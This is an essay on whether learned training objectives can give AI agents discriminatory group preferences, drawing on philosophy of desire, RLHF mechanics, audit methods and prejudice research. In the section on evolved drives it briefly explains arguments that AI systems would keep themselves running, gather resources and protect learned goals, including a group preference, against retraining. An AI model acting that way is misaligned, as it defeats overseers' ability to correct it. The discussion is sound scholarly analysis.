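# Whether learned objectives can give artificial agents discriminatory preferences

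## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An artificial agent is a computer system that chooses what to do, such as which advertisement to show, which applicant to recommend or which sentence to write next. It has a discriminatory preference if it favours or disfavours people because of their sex, ethnicity, religion, nationality or other group membership. Engineers seldom write rules about groups into these systems. They write a procedure that learns from data, and in many cases the procedure also learns the objective, which is the standard used in training to judge which actions are better. Whether a learned objective can give an agent a discriminatory preference is a question for philosophy and psychology as well as computer science, because a widespread view of prejudice implies that it cannot.

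On one view, prejudice requires feelings such as fear, resentment and envy, which people evolved and machines did not. The idea comes up often in debates about courts. Raconteur's *FOR*, the favourable half of a for-and-against article on replacing jurors with software, says "Technology doesn't hold grudges" and suggests that machine learning could remove every discriminatory factor from a courtroom. Inforrm's *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026) argues, half in jest, that an AI judge never gets hungry or has a bad morning. The belief is not limited to lawyers. According to the review *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), people perceive machines as lacking self-interest and as less biased than humans.

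### The argument in premises

Advocates rarely spell the reasoning out. Written as a list, it looks like this:

1. Prejudice is a motivated dislike of a group.
2. Motives rest on emotions.
3. Emotions are products of evolution.
4. Machines did not evolve, and they have no emotions.
5. Therefore a machine that makes decisions about people will not discriminate between groups.

If machines have no emotions, and motives rest on emotions, then machines have no motives. Given the definition of prejudice in premise 1, they have no prejudice either. But it follows that they don't discriminate only if we add an unstated premise, that nothing except prejudice makes a decision-maker treat groups differently. A ticket machine that charges pensioners half price treats two groups differently without disliking either. Someone could therefore accept all four stated premises and still reject the conclusion.

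The claim about evolution matters less than it seems to. It is meant to support premise 4 but does so only partly, because the fact that emotions evolved does not show that nothing else could produce them.

A related argument reaches the same conclusion without mentioning emotion. In *The Technology of Outrage*, Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024) quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who describes learning algorithms as formulas that "know nothing about race, gender or socioeconomic status". They reply that many AI researchers also believe people are algorithms, and that together the two beliefs lead to the absurd conclusion that people cannot be biased. They therefore limit the claim to general learning algorithms before any exposure to data. An untrained algorithm contains nothing about any social group, but a trained model also includes what the algorithm learned from its data,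 and employers and courts use trained models.

Inforrm concedes that early language models were biased, attributes this bias to the human data they were trained on, and expects curated data and later reinforcement learning to reduce it. It is odd to rely on reinforcement learning without further inquiry, because its target for language models often comes from human judgements too.

### How training turns judgements into an objective

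A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into actions or text. In current systems it is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Reward is a number that scores an action, and reinforcement learning is training that makes actions followed by higher reward more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates these terms with a thermostat. It observes the room temperature, switches a heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. It switches at random at first, but over many trials it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold.

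The thermostat's designer can write the reward in one line. Nobody can do that for "a good answer to a question", so developers of language models derive the reward from people's choices. Suppose a firm wants an assistant that advises small employers on job applications. It starts with a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Everything the firm does to the model from then on is post-training. It first shows the model examples of questions with good answers, so that the model replies to a question and does not merely continue it. Then come three steps, which *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied to summaries of Reddit posts:

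1. The model receives an employer's question with an application attached, and writes two answers. One recommends an interview and the other is lukewarm. A paid reader picks the better answer. The firm collects thousands of these choices.
2. The firm fits a reward model to the choices. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single score, which is higher for answers that the readers would probably prefer.
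3. The assistant answers fresh questions, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning shifts the assistant towards answers that score well.

In this set-up the assistant is the policy, a whole answer is one action, and the score is the reward. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the model it started as. Lambert explains that they do this because the score is at best a proxy for what people want, and optimizing a proxy too hard gives bad results.

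Nobody in the firm has written anything about groups. But suppose the readers, without noticing, pick the lukewarm answer slightly more often when the applicant has a foreign surname. The surname then helps predict their choices, so a reward model fitted to predict those choices may score lukewarm answers about such applicants more highly. The model may instead miss the pattern if it is weak or if something else in the applications accounts for it.

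In some post-training, readers' tastes do not affect the score an answer receives. When a program can check an answer, as it can with a sum, developers can reward correctness directly, a method that Lambert calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

A learned objective is a scoring function that developers fit to data and then use as the target of optimisation. A reward model used this way is one example. A click predictor is another when an advertising system shows each visitor the advertisement with the highest predicted chance of a click.

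The acquired goal is what the trained agent itself comes to pursue, and it may differ from the objective that trained it. The reward model is separate from the assistant, and the firm can delete it when training ends, leaving a policy with certain tendencies. The assistant may pick up no bias from a reward model that marks down foreign surnames if few of the training questions contained any. It may keep a slant from the text it first learned to predict, even if the reward model is even-handed. It may also acquire a broader tendency than the readers showed, and give cool answers about tenants and borrowers with foreign surnames as well. An audit of the objective is therefore only indirect evidence about the agent.

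Researchers attribute a goal to an agent when its choices keep leading to the same result as circumstances change. Used this way, the word "goal" doesn't imply any feeling, and philosophers disagree about whether having such a goal is enough for having a desire.

### One hiring decision worked both ways

Economists distinguish two reasons why a decision-maker might treat people differently by group. One is statistical discrimination, which *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) defines as relying on visible features that have correlated with the relevant ones in the past, when the decision-maker cannot immediately see the relevant ones. The other is taste-based discrimination, in which the decision-maker intrinsically prefers one group over another.

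Suppose an employer wants recruits to stay for at least a year. Applicants come from the east or west of town. According to the employer's records, 80% of western recruits stayed that long, compared with 60% of eastern recruits. Two applicants, one from each side, submit otherwise identical applications.

An employer with no feeling about either side of town picks the westerner, who has an 80 per cent chance of staying, over the easterner, who has a 60 per cent chance. Suppose both applicants then work a trial month, after which the employer estimates the westerner's chance of staying at 70 per cent and the easterner's at 90. The employer now picks the easterner, because the address was only a way to estimate reliability and the trial month gave better information. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that real employers also gather information in stages, through interviews and internships.

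A second employer simply prefers westerners, and chooses as if every easterner's chance of staying were 25 points lower than it is. This employer also picks the westerner at the start. After the trial month, the westerner's chance of staying is 70% and the easterner's is 90%, which the employer treats as 65%. The westerner still gets the job, and the employer gives up 20 points of expected reliability. An observer could measure the strength of this preference by raising the easterner's chance of staying until the employer switched, which here happens above 95%.

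Nobody could tell these two employers apart on the day the applications arrive. Their behaviour differs only when better information comes in or when favouring the westerner means giving something up.

If readers who share the second employer's taste supply the comparisons for a reward model, the fitted score may contain the 25-point deduction because it helps to predict their choices, even though the model itself has no fondness for the west of the town. An assistant trained on that score could recommend rejecting the better eastern applicant without losing any reward, and the employer who took its advice would bear the loss. A learned objective might in this way produce discrimination that looks taste-based in an agent without tastes, because a human taste would have become part of the measure of success in its training.

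### Four senses of discriminating

The word "bias" doesn't distinguish such cases well, because in machine learning it also refers to the assumptions that any learner needs, for instance that the data lie along a straight line. Bridewell and colleagues would keep "bias" as a technical term for both people and machines, and reserve "prejudice" for persons. More specific descriptions make it easier to say what evidence would settle a claim.

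The weakest claim is that a system produces an unequal outcome, meaning that groups fare differently under it, whatever the cause. Counting is enough to establish this. If the assistant recommends half of the western applicants and a third of the eastern ones, the outcome is unequal. But counting recommendations cannot establish whether the assistant responded to the address or to something else, such as a driving licence, that fewer eastern applicants hold.

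A choice is group-sensitive if changing only the group mark in the case changes the decision. A tester can show this by submitting two applications that differ only in the mark and getting different decisions. Both employers in the example make group-sensitive choices at the start. Such choices may not show up in the totals, since a system could favour easterners for one job and westerners for another and recommend equal numbers of each overall.

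An intrinsic group preference is a group-sensitive choice that persists when the agent knows the individual's relevant qualities, or when the choice reduces the agent's reward. A tester can look for it by giving the agent the trial-month results and repeating the comparison, or by penalising the choice and checking whether the agent still makes it. The first test has a precedent in the psychology of prejudice. Gordon Allport, whom Bridewell and colleagues quote, held that a person who can correct mistaken judgements in the light of new evidence is not prejudiced.

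The two tests can give different results for an artificial agent. The assistant trained on the 25-point deduction would go on favouring westerners even with full information, but its reward would never penalise it for doing so. A tester who wanted to impose a penalty would have to introduce a new reward, such as one for recruits who actually stay the year.

Felt hostility, the strongest sense, is conscious dislike of a group. To establish it, an observer would need evidence that the system has conscious experience and that this experience includes dislike. The system's choices alone do not provide that evidence. A language model's statements about itself don't either, since it can produce a hateful sentence from patterns in its training text. The popular argument is most plausible for felt hostility, but its conclusion is about decisions, and an applicant can lose a job through any of the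 weaker kinds of discrimination.

### The counterfactual swap

The standard test for a group-sensitive choice is the counterfactual swap, in which a tester changes only the group mark in a case, runs the case again and compares the two results. For example, the tester might give the hiring assistant the same application twice, first under the name Peter Newman and then under the name Piotr Nowak. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the tester repeats the swap over many applications and pairs of names and looks at the average difference. A reward model is easier to test because it returns a number for a fixed text, and the tester can subtract one number from the other.

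The main weakness of the method is that a name or a dialect conveys more than group membership. A name can suggest a person's age, social class, region and religion, and some names are rarer in text than others. Dialect conveys even more, because spelling and grammar suggest schooling, and rewriting a letter in another dialect changes its tone and perhaps its meaning. If Piotr gets a less friendly answer than Peter, the tester knows that the name made the difference, but not whether it did so through ethnicity, a guess about his English or the rarity of the name.

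Testers can narrow down the reason for a gap in how groups are treated. They can use many names for each group and match the names for the age and class they suggest. They can state the group outright, though few real applications contain such a sentence and its oddity may affect the answer. They can also add the information that the name might stand in for, such as a certificate in English. If the gap then closes, the name was probably serving as a predictor. If it stays open, an intrinsic preference becomes more likely, but statistical discrimination can't be ruled out because no application lists every relevant quality. Experiments with invented groups come closest to ruling it out, because the experimenter decides every way in which the members differ, but the findings may not apply to real groups.

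A test that swaps only names can miss other sources of unequal outcomes, because it leaves the address, the school and the hobbies in place. For example, an assistant that ignores names but marks down eastern postcodes will pass the test.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

No available kind of evidence directly tests whether machines have emotions or where emotions came from. We can learn much without settling either point, because someone can accept premises 3 and 4 in full and still ask whether the conclusion follows.

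| Kind of evidence | Part of the argument it bears on | What the design can show |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical analysis | Premises 1 and 2 | Whether a motive or a prejudice without emotion is a coherent idea |
| Studies of people | Premises 1 and 2, as claims about human psychology | Whether group preferences in people depend on emotion |
| Simulations and invented groups | Premise 2 and the unstated premise that only prejudice makes decision-makers treat groups differently | Group-sensitive choice, and intrinsic preference where the experimenter controls every relevant quality |
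| Audits of reward models | The unstated premise | Whether a learned objective scores groups differently, which leaves the acquired goal open |
| Training experiments | The unstated premise | Whether training on an objective changes how a policy treats groups |
| Tests of released language models | The conclusion | Group-sensitive choice, and evidence of intrinsic preference if the test supplies the relevant qualities or sets a price |
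| Records from systems in use | The conclusion | Unequal outcomes for real people, often without their cause |

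## Philosophical arguments on whether motivation and prejudice require emotion

The popular argument that machines want nothing because they feel nothing depends on its second premise, that motives rest on emotions. The best-known philosophical support for that premise comes from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. He argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act.

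### Hume and the calm passions

In Hume's account, people use reasoning to work out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and to find out what causes what. A merchant adds up an account to learn what sum will pay his debt, so the arithmetic serves something he already wants. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another gives someone no reason to act if they are indifferent to both. The motivation has to come from something else, which Hume calls a passion.

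This appears to favour premise 2, but it also counts against the possibility of a judge or recruiter who decides by reason alone. On Hume's view, the employer's figures for eastern and western recruits can't lead to a choice unless someone cares whether recruits stay. Likewise, a program with the same figures can't rank two applicants unless somebody gives it a standard. In a trained assistant, the learned objective provides that standard. So if Hume is right, the software must have something that functions like a passion in order to decide anything.

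Hume also doesn't expect reason to keep preferences fair. He writes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. For him, a passion is unreasonable only when it rests on a false supposition or leads someone to choose means that won't work. For example, someone may want a fruit because he thinks it tastes good, and stop wanting it once convinced that it doesn't. The employer who picked the westerner for reliability could likewise change the decision after a trial month. The employer who simply prefers westerners has made no mistake of fact, so the preference is not unreasonable in Hume's strict sense.

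Hume adds that some passions are hard to notice. Calm desires cause little emotion, and people know them mainly by their effects. His examples include benevolence, the love of life, kindness to children and resentment. Because these desires cause no disturbance, people mistake them for reason. In a later work, Hume says that what people commonly call reason is itself a general and calm passion. An employer with a calm preference for westerners might sincerely say they judged the applications on their merits.

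It is less clear whether a machine could have a calm passion. Hume says that we know these desires by their effects, and a machine's choices have effects. But he also says that calm passions produce little emotion, which is not the same as none, and he traces attraction and aversion to the prospect of pleasure or pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* notes that scholars still dispute what he meant by his thesis about reason, so we can't settle from his text whether a motive could exist without any feeling. He does allow for motives without agitation, and people often mean agitation when they say that machines lack emotion.

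### Desire as a disposition to act

Later philosophers have mostly asked about desire, a broader term than passion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), on the most widely held theory, to want something is to be disposed to act. The simplest version, on which a creature wants whatever it is disposed to bring about, wrongly implies that a person who stutters wants to stutter. The usual solution is to add belief, so that wanting a mango means being disposed to do whatever seems likely to get one, such as going to the shop or asking a friend. On this view, pleasure at the thought of mangoes normally accompanies the desire but isn't part of it. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account of this type as characterising desire by its role in producing action together with belief, rather than by any particular feeling.

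Adding a belief requirement to the theory changes how it applies to a reinforcement-learning agent. Suppose the assistant trained on the 25-point deduction marks down every application with an eastern address. On the simplest version of the theory, it wants westerners to get the jobs. If the theory also requires belief, the deduction may reflect no more desire than a stutter does. A tester could learn more by removing the addresses. If the assistant then used bus routes and school names to work out who lived in the east, and still favoured the other applicants, it would be finding new means to the same result, which is much better evidence of a desire. The assistant would have to do this in situations unlike its training, since a model can also learn to mark down particular schools one at a time.

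Critics such as Galen Strawson think the theory leaves out consciousness, which he holds is essential to desire. He thinks pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely tied to desire. He imagines creatures that can't act at all but find some things pleasant and others unpleasant, and these creatures seem to want what pleases them. If he is right, a machine that feels nothing has no desires, however it behaves. This is the best support for Premise 2. But pleasure often seems to result from getting what one wants, in which case the desire must already exist as a separate state.

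Other philosophers reject premise 2 on opposite grounds, arguing that a judgement of what is good can move a person without any earlier desire, as when a parent goes to a school meeting because it seems good to go. This view also contradicts Hume. It doesn't obviously support the claim that a machine can be motivated, since the machine would need to judge things good. It is also hard to apply to animals, because rats want to get away from cats, apparently without any concept of goodness.

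### Schroeder's account of desire as reward learning

Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire is the existing theory closest to machine learning. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, sets out three candidates for the essence of desire: that it leads to action, that it involves pleasure, and that it opens a creature to learning from reward. He defends the third. He holds that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system is the common cause of the action, the pleasure and some of the attention that people associate with wanting something. The philosopher Carolyn Morillo had agreed about the system but identified its activity with pleasure. Schroeder considers pleasure only one of its effects, and some evidence favours him, since rats deprived of the system can still enjoy tastes and some drugs cause pleasure by another route. On his theory, the system itself carries out unconscious learning, and to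 want something is to represent it in a way that drives this learning.

The inference from learning to desire depends on a claim about the word "reward", which a review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reconstructs. Learning theorists call something a reward if it reinforces behaviour, while in ordinary speech a reward is something one desires and is given. If these are the same thing, the science of reinforcement can reveal the nature of desire, much as chemistry revealed the nature of water. Someone who thinks the two merely tend to occur together can reject the inference.

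Schroeder's theory also implies that a creature unable by nature to move or feel could have desires if it represented and learned in the right way. For example, it could want sunny days without enjoying them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this hard to accept, although a defender can reply that discoveries about the nature of things are often hard to accept.

The theory has an odd implication for the hiring assistant. The reward model's scores drive learning, but the learning happens in the policy, a separate network. The philosopher Patrick Butlin, in a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, points out that in a simple form of such training the reward arrives after the network has produced its output, so it changes the network's adjustable numbers but not how the network handled that input. If anything here has a desire in Schroeder's sense,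 it may be the whole training arrangement. Once the firm deletes the reward model and stops the learning, the released assistant would seem to have no desires, even if it went on recommending westerners. This conclusion would not carry over to an assistant that kept learning from employers' ratings.

Butlin has a separate objection to Schroeder. According to an abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, his *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017) sharply distinguishes desires from basic drives, such as the drive for food, and presents this distinction as an advantage over Schroeder's theory.

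### Butlin and Dung on artificial agents

A goal may be easier to establish than a desire. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts with the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that a creature's behaviour is action when the creature has learned to produce it in response to an internal state because that state correlates with some feature of the world. On this view, a bird that has learned to eat red pellets is acting when it eats them. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, is also acting when it labels pictures as it has learned to do. Butlin thinks it is a mistake to count this as action because AlexNet does not pursue any goal.

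He therefore adds a condition. The learning process must be sensitive to instrumental value, which means that it favours outputs because of what they make possible later. Reinforcement learners can do this by a method called Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each action it corrects the estimate in the direction of

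R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a discount that makes later reward count for less.

Suppose that turning left in a game gives 1 point and ends the game. Turning right gives nothing but leads to a door, and opening the door gives 10 points and ends the game. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the system makes each correction in full. When it first opens the door, the correction is 10 + 0 − 0, so its estimate for opening the door becomes 10. The next time it turns right, the correction is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, so its estimate for turning right becomes 9. Its estimate for turning left is at most 1, so the system gives up an immediate point to reach the door.

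AlexNet cannot learn how its outputs affect its later inputs, because its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. For the same reason, Butlin denies that language models trained only to predict the next word are agents. He also denies that a network trained to copy a reinforcement learner's moves exactly is an agent, because its training took no account of the moves' consequences. On his account, agency depends on how a system was trained, so a reinforcement learner remains an agent after its training stops. On this point, a released assistant can meet Butlin's requirements more easily than Schroeder's.

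Whether the hiring assistant meets Butlin's condition depends on how one describes its training. He says that systems for solving bandit problems, in which a learner chooses among options with different payoffs but never changes the situation, are not generally agents. Training the assistant looks much like a bandit problem if a whole answer is one action and the next question doesn't depend on it. If each word is an action, the training looks more like the game with the door, because earlier words change what can follow. A system trained to run an entire recruitment round, from advertisement to offer, would be a clearer case of agency.

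A system can make group-sensitive choices without being an agent. A click predictor, for example, does not meet the condition for agency, because it learns from recorded pairs of visitors and clicks. It can still show an advertisement for a well-paid job to men more often than to women if men clicked on such advertisements more often in the past.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung prefers to assess agency on five scales rather than give a yes-or-no verdict. The scales measure how far a system pursues goals, starts its own activity, affects the world without help, plans ahead and acts for reasons. He counts a system as having a goal, in the minimal sense, if attributing one helps predict what it does. A chess program trying to capture the opponent's queen meets this condition, unlike a pocket calculator. The hiring assistant might have a goal in this sense but score low on other scales,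 since it responds only when asked and an employer has to act on its advice.

What psychologists call goal-directed control is more demanding than this. The agent represents possible outcomes, values them and works out which action leads to the best one. Under habitual control, it has only learned which actions tend to be rewarded. Experimenters distinguish the two in animals by making an outcome less attractive. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food and keeps pressing after the food has lost its appeal, it is acting from habit.

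This complicates the test for an intrinsic group preference. An assistant that still favours westerners after the trial month might have recruiting westerners as a goal, or it might have kept a habit from training, when the address was useful. The eastern applicant loses the job in both cases, and the persistence of the choice alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems which search ahead with a model of their environment can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. Dung replies that this is only goal-directed control. He proposes that an agent with reasons of its own has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them, which few people would say of an AI hiring assistant.

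Dung's definition of agency and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing* both allow for agents without feelings or an evolutionary past. Dung leaves consciousness out of his definition partly because it is hard to investigate, and he accepts that some forms of agency may require it. His account therefore makes an unfeeling agent conceivable but does not show that one with full agency could exist. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go further, arguing that many theories of mental states, combined with leading theories of wellbeing, imply that certain existing systems have wellbeing.

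### Bodies and having something at stake

Opponents reply that such accounts describe the outward signs of wanting but not wanting itself. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio offers one reason in *Descartes' Error* (1994), where he argues that emotion helps people decide. Past outcomes leave people with bodily reactions to options, such as an unpleasant feeling in the gut, which steer them away from bad choices before they begin to reason. Without these reactions, which he calls somatic markers, a person would have to compare every consequence of every option and might never finish. He drew on patients who made poor everyday decisions after brain injuries that left their intelligence largely intact. If machines were like these patients, we should expect them to decide badly, contrary to the popular argument.

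But machines do decide, and some decide well. In the game with the door, the estimates of 9 and 1 mark one option as better than the other. The Go-playing program AlphaGo has a network that evaluates possible future positions, and Butlin notes that these evaluations make the program more or less likely to choose moves leading to those positions. Damasio gives good grounds for thinking that a decision-maker needs some quick way of valuing options, and that in people the body supplies it, but he doesn't show that only a body could.

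His defender can answer that AlphaGo's values come from its engineers. An animal must keep its temperature and energy within narrow limits or die, so some things are good or bad for it whatever anyone thinks. Kingson Man and Damasio's *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019) therefore proposes robots made of vulnerable materials that would have to look after their own condition. AI-Humanity's talk abstract *Desire homuncularism* similarly suggests that complex desires must grow out of simpler ones and that systems like AlphaGo have no "skin in the game". Nothing happens to AlphaGo when it loses, and its numbers treat a loss as bad only because its engineers do. On this view, the hiring assistant has no preference for westerners either and only applies the preference that the readers had.

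Butlin argues against the claim that only living, self-maintaining systems have the interests needed for good and bad experiences. The argument has three premises: animals have such experiences in connection with events outside themselves, such as reproduction; non-living systems can replicate the internal processes behind these experiences; and conscious experience depends on internal features. Anyone who thinks life itself is essential will reject one of the last two premises, so the disagreement remains.

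Even if the bodily view is right, the popular argument still fails, because a device with nothing at stake can sort applicants by address. A human recruiter who worries about her reputation also has a motive to check her own judgement, and the device may lack that safeguard.

### Emotion-like representations in language models

The fourth premise is that machines have no emotions, a claim that recent research has made harder to state. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) discusses a paper by Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. Anthropic's researchers reported 171 internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, including curiosity, frustration and desperation. These are features of the network's internal activity that track the emotional tone of a conversation, and manipulating them changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic describes the results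 as evidence of "functional emotions", meaning patterns of perception and behaviour like those of a person influenced by an emotion, but does not claim that Claude feels anything.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* compares the effects of Claude's representations with how emotions reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation in living creatures. The representations altered Claude's output without a similar reorganisation, and the commentary finds the evidence on this function mixed.

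*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) explains why the effect of emotion representations on a model's behaviour is weak evidence that the model feels anything. A model that learns to predict human writing may learn how fear, anger, joy and shame relate to one another without having emotions of its own. It may represent fear because a character in a story is afraid, or because the user is. Manipulating that representation changes the model's output because the model uses it to predict text. Better evidence would be internal structure that follows the system's own history and circumstances, and that the emotion concepts in its training text can't fully explain. The findings also depend on the model and the method.

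Butlin says that evaluative representations in language models seem to come more from modelling a persona than from reinforcement learning in post-training. If so, a reward model need not be the main source of these representations.

To find out whether a model's representations of emotions affect how it treats groups, a tester could strengthen the representation of contempt or fear while running a counterfactual swap, and see whether the gap between Peter's and Piotr's results grew. If it did, something with a few of the effects of an emotion would be contributing to group-sensitive choices, but the tester still would not know whether the model felt the emotion.

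### Evolved drives and useful means

The third premise, that emotions are products of evolution, resembles an argument about the danger of machines taking power that the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and say that it doesn't supply the goal. Natural selection gave organisms the goal of survival. People expect intelligence and dominance to go together because intelligence was a key to dominance among our primate ancestors, but orangutans are intelligent and live largely alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear hierarchies. Zador and LeCun conclude that a machine that never went through natural selection had no need to develop a survival instinct, and so has no reason to want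 to rule anyone.

The standard reply appeals to goals rather than instinct. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that systems with very different goals will have reason to keep running, gather resources and protect their goals from change, because doing so helps them achieve those goals. A robot whose only goal is to win at chess can't win while it is switched off. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) calls this argument by its usual name, instrumental convergence, and observes that most commentators who imagine domineering machines rely on it and pay little attention to evolution.

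Others argue that machines, too, are subject to selection. According to Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety holds that competition among companies and militaries already amounts to natural selection and will make AI systems selfish.

Neither side discusses discrimination, and Zador and LeCun's argument doesn't extend to it. Even if they are right, the assistant can still mark down easterners, because the penalty came from the readers' choices and required no urge to survive or dominate. They also assume that machine intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it", but with a learned objective, people unknowingly set part of the goal through the data.

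Omohundro's argument doesn't directly show that agents will discriminate either, because it concerns means that help with almost any goal, such as staying switched on, and favouring westerners helps with hardly any. But a more modest argument of the same type does apply. Many goals depend on qualities that an agent can't observe, such as whether a borrower will repay. If a visible sign of group membership predicts such a quality, relying on it is an easy way to pursue any of those goals, and the result is statistical discrimination.

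Omohundro's point about protecting goals implies that an agent with a group preference might have reason to keep it when engineers tried to train it away. That would help to explain how the preference lasted, but not how it began. Hendrycks's argument does not explain its origin either. A selfish system puts itself before people, which gives it no particular reason to put one group of people before another. Competition could favour biased systems if customers wanted them, but then the bias would come from the customers.

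### Which definitions of prejudice exclude machines

The first premise defines prejudice as a motivated dislike. In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), Gordon Allport similarly describes ethnic prejudice as an antipathy that rests on a faulty and inflexible generalisation. A machine could meet the generalisation part of this definition. A trained model can contain a faulty generalisation, and if its training has ended, it may apply the same one to every new applicant, even after many easterners have proved reliable. But antipathy is a feeling, so Allport's definition excludes any machine without feelings.

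The philosopher Jorge Garcia argues in *The Heart of Racism* (1996) that racism lies in what people want and care about: ill will towards others because of their race, or disregard for their welfare for that reason. A system without desires can't wish anyone harm. The hiring assistant does disregard applicants' welfare, but equally for westerners and everyone else. Garcia also considers racism a moral failing, which presumably requires someone capable of caring.

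His account can still apply to the machine indirectly, because he allows that ill will in people can corrupt the institutions they run. If hostile readers had marked down foreign surnames, their hostility would have shaped the assistant, and one could call its recommendations racist in origin without attributing a will to it. If the readers bore no ill will and had merely found unfamiliar names harder to follow, that description would no longer fit, even though Piotr Nowak might get the same lukewarm answer.

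Endre Begby's *Prejudice: A Study in Non-Ideal Epistemology* (2021) treats prejudice as a kind of belief, a negative stereotype about a group, so on this account prejudice does not require emotion. Begby argues that people can sometimes hold such beliefs reasonably, given the evidence available to them. A machine with beliefs could therefore be prejudiced. The criteria for belief that Dung adopts require informational states that are separate from motives, combine with other information and change in response to evidence. A language model comes some way towards meeting these criteria if it uses the claim that easterners leave early when writing about jobs, rents and loans, and drops the claim when given better figures. A reward model that only returns a score does not, because its 25-point deduction makes eastern applicants count for less but is not a claim about them that could be true or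 false.

A belief-based account of prejudice fits a system that practises statistical discrimination better than it fits one that has absorbed someone's discriminatory tastes. The account has the same limitation with people, since an employer who favours westerners but believes nothing bad about easterners would not count as prejudiced.

Gabbrielle Johnson avoids the question of belief by defining bias through its function. In *The Structure of Bias* (2020), she argues that a bias leads from the information that someone belongs to a group to a conclusion that fits a stereotype of that group. The stereotype need not be stored as a belief, because it may lie only in how the system moves from one state to the next. Her *Algorithmic Bias* (2021) applies this account to programs that learn such patterns from data when nobody wrote the patterns in. Machines can be biased in this sense as readily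 as people can. The deduction also fits this definition if a low score counts as a conclusion.

The drawback of Johnson's account is its breadth. Much ordinary reasoning from limited evidence has the same structure, so calling a system biased in her sense is not yet a criticism. Someone who wants a word for hatred will reasonably prefer Allport's or Garcia's definition, and on those definitions a machine without feelings or a will cannot be prejudiced. The definitions leave open whether dislike is what makes people treat groups unequally, which researchers can test by studying human psychology.

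## Evidence from people on whether prejudice depends on emotion

In the popular argument, prejudice is a kind of dislike, and dislike is what makes people treat groups differently. Psychologists can test both claims on people. Susan Fiske's textbook chapter *Prejudice, Discrimination, and Stereotyping* distinguishes emotional prejudices (feelings about a group) from stereotypes (beliefs about it) and discrimination (behaviour towards it). The three often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

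Most of the research asks whether emotion contributes to discrimination. The popular argument needs the stronger claim that discrimination can't occur without it.

### Feelings and beliefs as predictors

There is good evidence that emotion contributes to prejudice. Talaska, Fiske and Chaiken (2008), in *Legitimating Racial Discrimination*, combined 57 studies and found that people's racial attitudes overall were moderately related to discrimination. Feelings about a group were twice as closely related to it as stereotypes and other beliefs were. Feelings predicted both observed and self-reported discrimination, while beliefs predicted only the self-reported kind. Observed behaviour is the better evidence, because people who think badly of a group may describe their own conduct in a way that fits their opinion.

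Some of these studies recorded only how participants treated members of the other group. Talaska and colleagues warn in a note that the correlations from such studies may be too high, because an attitude scale might pick out people who are aggressive or conformist with everyone. They cite a 1973 experiment on aggression by Genthner and Taylor, in which participants' racial attitudes were also related to how they treated people of their own race.

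Other studies mostly also find that feelings are better predictors than beliefs. *(Bad) Feelings about Meeting Them?* describes four earlier studies in which admiration, envy, contempt and pity predicted helpful and harmful tendencies better than stereotypes did. *The different faces of mental illness stigma* reports a similar pattern in attitudes to people with Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia, except that stereotypes were associated with passive harm, such as neglecting or excluding someone, and the expected emotions did not account for the link. The researchers call this puzzling and suggest that a problem with their measures may partly explain it, so the result only hints that people can neglect a group without feeling much about it.

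### Changing how people feel

A correlation doesn't show that the feeling causes the behaviour. Someone who has treated a group badly may come to dislike it, or a belief may produce both the feeling and the behaviour. Experimenters can better test whether feelings cause prejudice by changing participants' feelings and then measuring their prejudice.

In an experiment with about 210 people, most of them women, *Emotional relevance and prejudice* tested whether disgust from an unrelated source affects attitudes to ethnic minorities. Participants who felt disgust scored higher on the questionnaire's measure of prejudiced beliefs. This makes the meta-analysis's contrast between feelings and beliefs less clear, since a passing feeling changed what people said they believed. Scores for feelings and beliefs were also strongly correlated in this sample, at 0.61.

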